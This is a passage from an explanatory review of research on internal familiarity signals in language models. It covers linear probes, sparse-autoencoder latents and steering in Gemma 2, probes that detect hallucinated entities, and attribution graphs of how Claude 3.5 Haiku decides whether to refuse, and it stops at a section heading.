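# Internal familiarity signals in language models and what the models say they recognize

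## Exposure, familiarity, knowledge and report: the terms and how each is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. When asked a factual question, it sometimes produces a fluent, confident and false answer, called a *hallucination* (some researchers prefer *confabulation*). This is most likely when the question is about someone the training text hardly mentioned.

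*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with questions like "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" James is a famous basketball player, but Brown does not exist, and the model declined to answer about him. The two questions differ only in the name, so the difference in response must come from how the model processes the name. The researchers found patterns in the model's internal numbers that distinguish the two kinds of name before the model starts its answer.

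Talk of what a model "knows" runs four things together here:

- *Exposure* is the fact that a name or text occurred in the training data, whatever the model retains of it.
- A *familiarity signal* is a measurable pattern in the model's internal numbers that differs between names or texts it has met and ones it has not.
- *Knowledge* is the ability to state correct facts about the thing named.
- A *verbal claim* is what the model says in words about whether it knows or has seen something. One common form is the *knowledge refusal*, in which the model declines because it lacks information and not for safety reasons.

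Many developers do not publish their training data, so an outsider who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular article has to make a *membership judgment*, a decision about whether the text was in the data (a member) or not (a non-member). Asking the model yields only a verbal claim. Can the model's internal familiarity signal support a membership judgment that its verbal claim cannot?

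### Measuring the four, and how they come apart

Exposure is easy to measure when the training data are public, because researchers can count how often a name appears. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models trained entirely on a public collection called the Pile. For each type of fact, they took 500 real names and 500 invented ones and counted how often each appeared in the Pile. Depending on the type of fact, the median count was between 112 and 1,989 for the real names and between 0 and 2 for the invented ones, which can appear in the data by coincidence.

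For closed models, researchers use proxies for exposure. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates exposure from how embedded a thing is in literature and media, and uses invented names as the unfamiliar cases. Fame is a decent proxy for very famous or very obscure things, but a poor one for cases in between, such as a minor author or a little-read article, where a membership judgment would be most useful.

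Researchers measure knowledge by asking the model questions and grading the answers, so the result depends heavily on the pass mark. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. Their labels therefore record knowledge rather than exposure. A name that appeared a thousand times in training would still count as unknown if the model got every fact about it wrong.

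Researchers measure verbal claims by counting refusals and hedges or by asking the model directly. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) proposes a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A model scores high if it refuses mainly the questions it would get wrong, regardless of how often it refuses overall. Across 16 models, the paper finds that refusals can be unreliable even when accuracy is high.

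The familiarity signal probably tracks how often a name appeared in a model's training text more than whether it appeared at all. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models on famous athletes and on real athletes from the lower leagues. The models' activations separated the two groups with scores of 0.96 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, even though some of the lower-league athletes must have appeared in the training text. Brzezinka inferred exposure from fame rather than counting occurrences, so this interpretation is likely but not confirmed.

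A model can also have a strong familiarity signal for a name but know very little about the person. In the smallest Bielik model, a simple classifier separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but the model didn't give five correct answers out of five for any of the 42 famous athletes. The grading was harsh. It failed answers that ran into the length limit, and many of the other failed answers identified the person correctly but added a title he never won. A more lenient grader passed 6 of the 42. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the extreme case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model recognizes a name, knows nothing else about the person, and makes up an answer.

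The same gap exists for single facts. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The answer, Rod Steiger, was very likely in its training text, but the model confidently named someone else.

A model can claim to know something it doesn't, or claim not to know something it does. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected two-choice questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it. When that option was removed, the models got about 66 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If they knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, which makes *k* about a third. When asked why they had abstained, the models chose the explanation that the question was unanswerable in 94.6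 to 100 percent of cases. That last result is weaker than it looks, because the only other explanation offered was that the model was incapable of answering, and no option let a model report that it could have answered.

The Bielik models made the opposite error and almost never refused or hedged. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 of them about people who were obscure or invented, and an audit of all the answers found two refusals and one hedge.

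### Hidden states and linear probes

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates the vectors through a stack of *layers*. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector. In models of this kind, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so Srinivas and colleagues read the state at the last token of the name, where it can reflect the whole name. Kazei reads it at the last token of the question, just before the answer begins.

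A *linear probe* is a classifier on hidden states. It computes a score *w·h + c* by multiplying each number in the state *h* by a weight, summing the results and adding a constant. It labels a name "known" if the score is high and "unknown" if it is low. Training the probe selects the weights that best fit a set of labelled names and leaves the language model unchanged.

With so many weights, a classifier's good fit on the training names is almost no evidence that it has found a real pattern. Brzezinka compared 42 famous athletes with 42 invented ones, and the smallest Bielik model has 1,536 numbers per hidden state. In a space that large, a linear classifier can separate 84 points almost perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test on held-out items. Both Srinivas and colleagues and Kazei use five-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the items into five parts,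 train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

### Reading an AUROC

Most of the results on familiarity signals come as an AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive above a random negative. Suppose a probe gives these scores to six names (the scores are made up for the example):

| Name | Status | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeBron James | famous | 0.9 |
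| Robert Lewandowski | famous | 0.7 |
| Michael Joordan | invented | 0.6 |
| Adam Małysz | famous | 0.4 |
| Wilson Brown | invented | 0.3 |
| Roman Lewandowicz | invented | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the three famous names with each of the three invented ones gives nine pairs. The probe ranks James and Lewandowski above all three invented names, and Małysz above two but below the near-copy "Michael Joordan". It orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

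Removing Joordan from the list raises the AUROC to 1.0, though the probe is the same. AUROC depends on the comparison items as well as the probe, and easy negatives inflate it. A probe with a high AUROC for famous against invented names may not distinguish names a model has seen twice from names it has never seen.

An AUROC also doesn't set a cutoff, which is needed to judge membership for a single item. The probe above classifies four of the six names correctly with a cutoff of 0.5 and five with a cutoff of 0.35.

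Choosing the best of many layers also raises the score. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the search for the best layer, 5 percent of the searches still reached about 0.70 to 0.74 or more. A score of 0.7 may therefore be due to chance in a small experiment that chooses its layer after seeing the results.

### Latents, steering, and base and chat models

A probe needs labels. A *sparse autoencoder* does not: it is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time. Ferrando and colleagues write the reconstruction as

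x ≈ a(x)W + b

Here x is the hidden state, each row of W is one direction, b is a constant vector, and a(x) lists how strongly each direction is active. Most entries of a(x) are zero. A *latent* is one of these directions together with its activity. Researchers look for latents whose activity matches something they can name, such as the Gemma 2 latents that are active on known names or on unknown names.

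*Steering* changes a hidden state while the model is running. The researcher picks a direction d and a strength α, replaces x with

x + αd

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. If d is a row of W, this amounts to turning up that latent by hand.

What a steering or questioning experiment shows depends on whether it uses a base model or a chat model. A *base model* has only been trained to continue text, which rewards plausible guesses. A *chat model* is a base model trained further on conversations, often including examples of declining when information is lacking. Because a base model is trained to guess, its failure to refuse when asked for an invented cyclist's birthplace reveals little about its internal signal. Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base version of Gemma 2 and then used them to change the chat version's refusals, which suggests that chat training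 built on a distinction already present in the base model.

### Why decoding a signal does not show that the model uses it

When a probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the information in a form that a simple classifier can pick up, which researchers call *decodability*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists ways a good score can mislead: the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the target, the model's later layers may ignore what the probe found, or a flexible enough probe may fit noise. A probe may also memorize its training examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check for this, a control task in which researchers give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those as well.

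Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model's hidden states and what the model uses to answer. They took a probe that predicts from the hidden states of a Gemma 2 chat model whether a statement is true, and split those states into latents. They ranked the latents by how much weight the probe gives them, and separately by how sensitive the model's own True/False answer is to them. Only 22 latents appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Deleting latents that ranked high in both flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting an equal number that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 percent. When the researchers made the rankings on one half of the statements and tested on the other, deleting latents that ranked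 high in both flipped 12.2 percent of answers, against 8.5 percent for those that only the probe weighted heavily. The size of the difference is therefore less certain than the first results suggest.

The information a probe can decode and the information that affects a model's answer can differ in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count at positions that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the hidden states changed the answer at positions where a probe found little information about the count.

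Steering comes closer to testing cause and effect, because the researcher changes the hidden state and observes the output. But it shows only that a push along d can change behavior. Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice as long as the hidden state, and ordinary text may never move the state that far. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, 50 to 81 degrees apart, and a push along any of them turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. At most one of the three can be the direction that the model's refusals normally depend on, and perhaps none is.

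One control is to push equally hard along random latents, which shows whether any large disturbance would have had the same effect. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it, because the model then runs on ordinary input with only that direction missing. Ferrando and colleagues used both controls. When they edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. This still doesn't prove that the unknown-name signal itself causes refusals, because the edit also removes anything else the model encodes along that direction.

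To explain why a model refuses or hallucinates, researchers have to show that it uses the familiarity signal. They don't have to show this to judge membership, meaning whether a text was in the training data, because a trace of that data would be evidence even if no later layer used it. But a membership judgment is unreliable if the probe relies on a correlated cue, such as the odd spelling of invented names or the date and style of a text, because the probe would then give the same result whether or not the model had seen the text.

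## Gemma 2: features that fire on known and on unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues posted their study of Gemma 2 in November 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers, and repeated much of the work on the larger Gemma 2 9B and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### Which names counted as known

The names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 movies, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The model had to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and a program compared each completion with the Wikidata entry, allowing for small differences in spelling. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got none right. The researchers used 50 percent of the labelled names to find latents, 10 percent to choose settings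 and 40 percent for testing.

Ferrando and colleagues admit that these labels contain errors, and they aimed only for a reasonable split. The model can get a fact right by chance for an unfamiliar name, and it can get the tested facts wrong for a familiar one.

Guessing probably affects some entity types more than others. The model had up to six chances to get a fact right about a movie (director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast), and a genre is easy to guess. It can often guess a city's country from the city's name. The facts about a player were his birthplace, birth date and teams, which are harder to guess. A "known" movie may therefore be less familiar to the model than a "known" player.

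Many of the "unknown" names were probably in Gemma's training text, since they are real entries in a public database. This is the more serious problem for judging whether a name was in that text. Google has not published the text, so outsiders can't check which names it contains.

### Choosing a latent that works for every type of name

Google provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2, under the name Gemma Scope. Ferrando and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of each name and recorded which latents were active. These autoencoders set a latent's activity to exactly zero below a threshold, so "active" has a clear meaning. Each latent then got a *separation score* for known names:

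s(known) = share of known names on which it fires − share of unknown names on which it fires

The score for unknown names, s(unknown), is the same subtraction in reverse order. A score of 1 means the latent fires on every name of one kind and none of the other, and a score of 0 means it fires equally often on both.

A latent that separates known from unknown names only for basketball players might respond to something about basketball. The researchers therefore scored each latent on four types of name and picked the one whose lowest score was highest. The counts below are invented to illustrate this, with 100 known and 100 unknown names of each type.

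| Type | Latent A fires on (known / unknown) | A's score | Latent B fires on (known / unknown) | B's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 95 / 5 | 0.90 | 70 / 10 | 0.60 |
| Movies | 90 / 10 | 0.80 | 65 / 10 | 0.55 |
| Songs | 85 / 10 | 0.75 | 60 / 12 | 0.48 |
| Cities | 40 / 20 | 0.20 | 62 / 12 | 0.50 |

Latent A scores higher on three of the four types, but the rule picks latent B because B's worst score is 0.48 and A's is 0.20. This trades some accuracy on individual types for a signal that is more likely to be about familiarity in general. The researchers also excluded latents that fired on more than 2 percent of random tokens from the Pile, since those wouldn't be specific to names.

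If a latent is read only as on or off, its separation score s converts to an AUROC of (1 + s)/2, so B's score of 0.60 on players corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80.

In Gemma 2 2B the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked for all four types were also concentrated in the middle layers. The search found a known-name latent in layer 13 and an unknown-name latent in layer 15. The unknown-name latent fires on "Michael Joordan", on the movie "20 Angry Men" and on an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-name latent fires on the real versions. The examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that the latents respond to the whole name, since most of the words in the fake titles are familiar.

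Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two latents in the chat version of the model. On 800 held-out names, the known-name latent reached an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-name latent 0.745. Both are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but classifying names with either latent would still produce many errors, even though the data set leaves out borderline cases.

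### Songs the model could not have met

Ferrando and colleagues came closer to testing exposure when they counted how often each latent fired on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Known-name latent fires | Unknown-name latent fires | Neither fires (at least) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 23% |
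| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | 10.6% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and gives the share of titles on which neither latent fires, assuming the two never fire on the same title. The pattern is in the expected direction in all three models. But someone who used Gemma 2 2B's latents to judge whether a song was new to the model would get no answer for at least four titles in ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-name latent fired on more than a fifth of the new songs. Some of those titles may not have been new, because songs reuse common phrases and older titles. The researchers acknowledge that the titles may overlap with the training data.

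The latents might also be responding to how predictable a token is rather than to familiarity. The last token of a famous name is generally easy to predict, as "Men" is after "12 Angry", so a latent that responded to predictable tokens would look like a familiarity signal. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues ran the models on ordinary web text and correlated each latent's activity with the probability the model had given to the token. The correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07, so the researchers concluded that predictability alone can't explain the latents.

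This evidence is weaker than the small correlations suggest, at least for the known-name latent. That latent fires on only 0.6 percent of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, and a signal that is almost always off can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. For a signal that is either on or off, the correlation is the difference between the two group averages, in standard deviations, times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of tokens on which the signal is on. With p = 0.006, the square root is 0.077. If we treat the latent as an on/off signal, the measured correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens on which it fires are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest, which is a large difference. This objection is much weaker for the unknown-name latent, which had a correlation of zero.

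### Turning the latents up

In the paper's best-known experiments, Ferrando and colleagues intervened on the chat model. They turned the sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and took 100 questions about unknown names. They added a latent's direction to the hidden states at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The strength α was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the hidden state. They counted an answer as a knowledge refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases about lacking information.

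Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. With the unknown-name latent turned up, it refused almost all of them, for all four types of name. It also refused to give LeBron James's birthplace, which it otherwise gave correctly. Ten random latents, turned up by the same amount at the same layer, served as the comparison.

Turning up the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly. In the paper's example, the unsteered model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, the invented player. The steered model said he was a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

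The paper also shows how one answer changes with the steering strength, α. Leo Barnhorst is a player in the data set whom the model doesn't know. Asked where he was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At α = 100 it still said Germany, and at 200 and 300 it said it had no access to such information. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and from 700 upward its answers started with broken fragments of text. The strengths used in the main experiment were close to the range where the output degrades here.

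The latents came from autoencoders trained on the base model. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, the later chat training included examples meant to encourage refusals to reduce hallucinations. This training probably connected refusals to the distinction the base model already made between known and unknown names. If so, a base model may carry the signal even though it never refuses, and a researcher could read it there without relying on the model's answers.

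### How the latents affect the recall of facts

Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the latents interact with the parts of the model that retrieve facts. An *attention head* is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to a later one, and its *attention score* for a token is how much it copies from that token. To find the heads that matter, they used *activation patching*. They saved hidden states from a run on a known name, pasted them into a run on an unknown name, and measured how far the model's prediction moved toward the answer for the known name.

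They found that early heads gather the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads then extract facts from that token and move them to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Two of these later heads work for all four types of name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

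These heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering the unknown-name latent upward lowered this attention even for known names, and steering the known-name latent upward raised it for unknown names. The latents may therefore control how much the model retrieves about a name, as well as whether it refuses.

In each model, the researchers compared the effects of the known-name and unknown-name latents on attention with those of ten random latents. The known-name latent raised attention significantly more than the random latent in 10 of 10 comparisons in Gemma 2 2B, 10 of 10 in Gemma 2 9B and 7 of 10 in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-name latent lowered attention significantly in 9 of 10 comparisons in Gemma 2 2B, 1 of 10 in Gemma 2 9B and 10 of 10 in Llama 3.1 8B. The low count in Gemma 2 9B may only reflect which latent the search ranked first, because the second-ranked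 unknown-name latent lowered attention significantly in 9 of 10 comparisons.

### Asking the model whether it knows the name

When a model refuses to answer, it makes an indirect verbal claim about whether it knows a name. Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no.", and repeated the question with other names. They compared the model's *logits*, the raw scores it gives to each possible next word, by subtracting the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". A positive difference means the model favors "Yes".

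The difference was positive even for unknown names, meaning the model favored "Yes" when asked whether it knew players, movies, cities and songs about which it had failed every factual question. Turning up the unknown-name latent on known names moved the answer toward "No", and turning up the known-name latent on unknown names moved it further toward "Yes". The researchers describe the effect on the model's expression of uncertainty as slight. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern.

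The same latent that made the model refuse almost every question had only a modest effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. The two experiments aren't perfectly comparable, because one counts refusals and the other measures a shift in scores. The question about the model's knowledge was also tested in only one wording, and its opening, "Are you sure you know", may invite a yes regardless of the name.

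The model's answer could still be informative even if it leans toward "Yes" for unknown names. If the lean is larger for known names, the logit difference could still rank names correctly, and the problem would be the cutoff between yes and no. The experiment also didn't test the correction that would matter most in practice, turning up the unknown-name latent on an unknown name to see whether the model changes its answer to "No".

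In the abstract on the conference's website, Ferrando and colleagues write that the latents show that models "can have self-knowledge". In the paper itself, they write only that models might have it. The weaker wording fits the yes-or-no results better, because the model has an internal state that differs between known and unknown names, but that state has little effect on its direct answers about what it knows.

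### A separate latent for uncertain answers

A model can recognize a name and still lack the fact it is asked for. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched for a second kind of latent, one that predicts whether the model's answer will be wrong. They excluded questions the model refused to answer and compared its correct answers with its errors. They read the hidden state just before the answer, at a token that marks the model's turn.

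The main result comes from Gemma 2B, an older model with 18 layers, not from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers ranked the latents by a t-statistic, which is the difference between a latent's average activity on correct and on wrong answers, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They again kept the latent whose lowest score across types was highest. They excluded players from this test because the model refused almost every question about them.

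The chosen latent separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary web text, it activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a game whose platforms are "TBA". It seems to represent missing information in general, and it also activates before answers the model is likely to get wrong. This makes it useful for predicting hallucination but a poor measure of whether a name appeared in the training text, since a question can be unanswerable for many other reasons.

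### Whether the latents matter at ordinary strengths

Steering this strongly leaves open whether the latents cause the model's ordinary refusals, so Che and Li tested this. They first repeated the published steering at α = 400 on 400 questions about unknown names. The share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 33 to 79 percent. The original experiment found near-total refusal, but Che and Li used the lowest of its steering strengths and graded the answers with a language model instead of a list of phrases.

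They then changed the unknown-name latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of what it reaches on real inputs, raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Setting it to the value that the published steering produces, which is higher than any they saw on real inputs, raised refusals by 12 points. The full steering raised refusals by 46 points, so much of the published effect probably comes from steering the tokens after the name.

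Che and Li also swapped the latents' natural values between matched questions, pairing 148 questions about unknown names with questions of the same type about known names. The model declined a net 41 more of the questions about unknown names. If the unknown-name latent drives that difference, copying its value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question should make the model decline more often. This produced a net 5 additional declines, or 12 percent of the difference. Copying in the other direction removed 7 percent of the difference. For the known-name latent, the corresponding figures were 5 and 20 percent. With so few cases, none of the four effects was distinguishable from zero, and the test could have missed a moderate effect.

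The known-name latent also failed a test on factual accuracy. The test used 500 things with both a common name and a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also known as BFP4F. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the entire hidden state from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered 10.6 points of that gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none. The hidden state at that token therefore contains information that helps the model answer, but this latent doesn't carry it.

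These results can be reconciled with the apparently conflicting finding that refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights to remove the unknown-name direction. The weight edit removes the direction at every layer and every token, while Che and Li changed one layer at one token. Che and Li show that this difference matters for another direction, which controls refusals of instructions. Removing that direction at one place lowered refusals by about 5 points, and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The unknown-name direction may have most of its effect at later tokens, where it might no longer represent whether the name is familiar.

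The autoencoder may also have caused the failure, because a single latent may capture only part of a signal that the model spreads over many directions. Che and Li therefore tried a simpler direction, the difference between the average hidden state for unknown names and the average for known names.

| Model and direction | Share of the refusal gap produced by copying the value in | Share removed by copying it out |
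| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-name latent | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-name latent | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, difference of averages | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difference of averages | 0.89 | 0.07 |

In Llama, an ordinary value of this direction is almost enough to make the model decline questions about names it knows. Removing the direction barely helps the model answer questions about names it doesn't know, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the pattern is reversed. Familiarity therefore probably affects refusals in both models, with the two published latents being only a small part of the mechanism.

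Che and Li also describe two follow-ups by other groups. One found that the direction that detects invented names can differ from the direction that steers refusals. The other tried to repeat the steering result in Qwen. That group found that steering a single latent did not improve the model's calibration, and that switching off several at once increased hallucination.

None of this counts against using the latents as detectors, because their AUROCs held up in the same audit.

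### Larger models and other languages

Ferrando and colleagues found mostly similar results in Llama 3.1 8B. The best latents were again in the middle layers, steering with the unknown-name latent increased refusals, and removing its direction from the weights reduced them. Llama already refused most questions about unknown names, so the researchers added questions about known names to leave room for an increase. However, turning up the known-name latent did not reduce refusals. Steering had weaker effects in both Llama and Gemma 2 9B than in Gemma 2 2B. Two larger models are too few to establish a trend with size, but their weaker effects are a reason not to assume that the 2B results carry over to much bigger models. In Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far more capable model, familiar names similarly help switch off a refusal.

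The experiments on Gemma used English prompts, and a signal tied to English spelling would be of limited use. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy probed hidden states while models processed known and unknown questions in several languages (*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, 2025). They found the distinction between known and unknown questions in the middle to middle-upper layers in every language, roughly where the Gemma latents are. The differences between languages had a simple linear structure, so the researchers could transfer the ability to make this distinction from one language to another with a fixed correction and no further training. The languages thus seem to share much of the signal, although a probe fitted in one may need adjusting to work in another.

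That study used probes on whole questions, so it doesn't show that the two Gemma latents fire correctly outside English. The more recent *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) covers Polish names in twelve models, including Gemma 4.

### Detecting invented names in long answers

In all of these experiments, the researcher supplies the name. In ordinary use, a model often produces names itself in the middle of a long answer, and some of them are false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token as the model writes it. The team overlaps with the one that found the Gemma latents, but it used supervised probes instead of searching for single latents.

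Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with smaller experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. They gave the models prompts that called for many specific details, including biographies, legal cases and requests for citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, places and citations in each answer and searched the web for evidence of each. An item counted as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or found too little information about it.

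The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with them on 84 percent of 50 items. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 729 of them, or 81 percent, and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged items. The probes were both trained and tested on such labels, so the scores below are approximate.

The simpler detector is a linear probe on a late layer, about 95 percent through the model. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error is often in one place, such as the last digits of a year. A stronger version also trains *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. The adapters improve detection but also change the model's behavior. The researchers noticed that some versions expressed uncertainty more often in their answers.

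The comparison methods measure how uncertain the model is about its words. One of them, *semantic entropy*, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
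| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes have their largest advantage on long answers. On short answers the advantage is smaller, and in Llama 3.1 8B a simple uncertainty measure beat the linear probe on TriviaQA by 0.94 to 0.92. Probes trained on short answers also scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Most results on the Gemma latents come from short questions, so they may overstate how well a detector would work on ordinary text.

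An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10 percent of true items, the best probe caught 72 percent of the hallucinated items in LongFact. Suppose an answer contains 100 names and dates, 20 of them false. The probe would flag about 14 of the false ones and 8 of the true ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also tried replacing the model's answer with "I don't know" whenever the probe scored a token too high. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Without the replacements, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80 percent of the questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. The replacements made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the method too unreliable to deploy.

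A probe trained in one model also worked on other models' answers, losing only about 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. It can't be relying on the writing model's internal uncertainty, because the reading model receives only the finished text. The probe may be picking up the reading model's familiarity with the names, or features of the wording that false details share across models. Larger models made better detectors, and every probe did worse on text from larger models. Both results somewhat favor familiarity. Obeso and colleagues suggest that large models state true facts that a smaller model never learned and so can't distinguish from inventions.

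This is close to a membership judgment, where a model reads a text that someone else wrote, but the labels are different. These probes learned to separate true details from false ones, and training penalized them for flagging a real name that was not in the model's data. A membership probe would have to flag exactly those names, so it would need labels that record whether each name was in the model's data.

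## Claude 3.5 Haiku: a default refusal that a familiar name switches off

The Gemma experiments show that altering a familiarity signal can change whether a model refuses, but they don't show how. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a familiarity signal affects refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They concluded that when Haiku acts as an assistant, it declines to answer unless features that respond to familiar names suppress the refusal.

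The refusal depends on the chat format. The researchers first gave Haiku plain text to continue, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with pickleball, which was a guess because Batkin is an invented person. They then asked it as a user would: "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." Haiku apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

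### What an attribution graph contains

An *attribution graph* is a map of which features raise or lower which others while a model processes one prompt. Because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the output of Haiku's neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates the computation that changes a hidden state, which lets researchers follow an effect from one feature to the next. Each active feature becomes a node, and each line between two nodes has a number for how much the first feature raises or lowers the second. The researchers then removed the nodes that mattered little and grouped the rest by hand, according to the kind of text that activates them.

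### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

In the Batkin question, features related to sport raise the scores of first words that name a sport, but a group labeled "can't answer" has a larger effect and raises the score of an apology. In other text, the "can't answer" features are active when an assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information.

The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active on almost any prompt in chat format, so they are on before the model has processed anything about Batkin. A group of features called "unknown name" activates them further. The pieces of the name "Michael Batkin" and a general first-name feature activate this group, and Lindsey and colleagues infer that it is also on by default whenever a name appears.

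The label "unknown name" needs some caution. These features fire consistently on last names, and the researchers named them for their role in the graph. They didn't select the features by testing many known and unknown names, which is how Ferrando and colleagues found theirs in Gemma.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate two other groups of features, "known answer" and "known entity", which are active when a user asks about something the model is likely to know. The Jordan features and both of these groups reduce the activity of the "can't answer" features.

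Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chat format adds 4 to a "can't answer" feature and the unknown-name group adds 3. The total of 7 keeps the feature active, and the model apologizes. For Jordan, the chat format still adds 4, but the unknown-name group adds nothing and the known-answer group subtracts 6, so the total is −2 and the feature stays off.

In the real measurements, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups were at 10 percent or less of their Batkin activation when the question was about Jordan. The "known answer" group was at 28 percent of its Jordan activation when the question was about Batkin. An invented name therefore still partly activates the known-answer features, so anyone using them as a detector would have to choose a cutoff.

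The graph also shows two routes to "Basketball". One starts from the Jordan features, and the other starts from the word "sport" and raises the score of any sport. The second route is also present for Batkin, which explains why Haiku names a sport rather than something unrelated once its refusal is switched off.

### Turning the groups up and down

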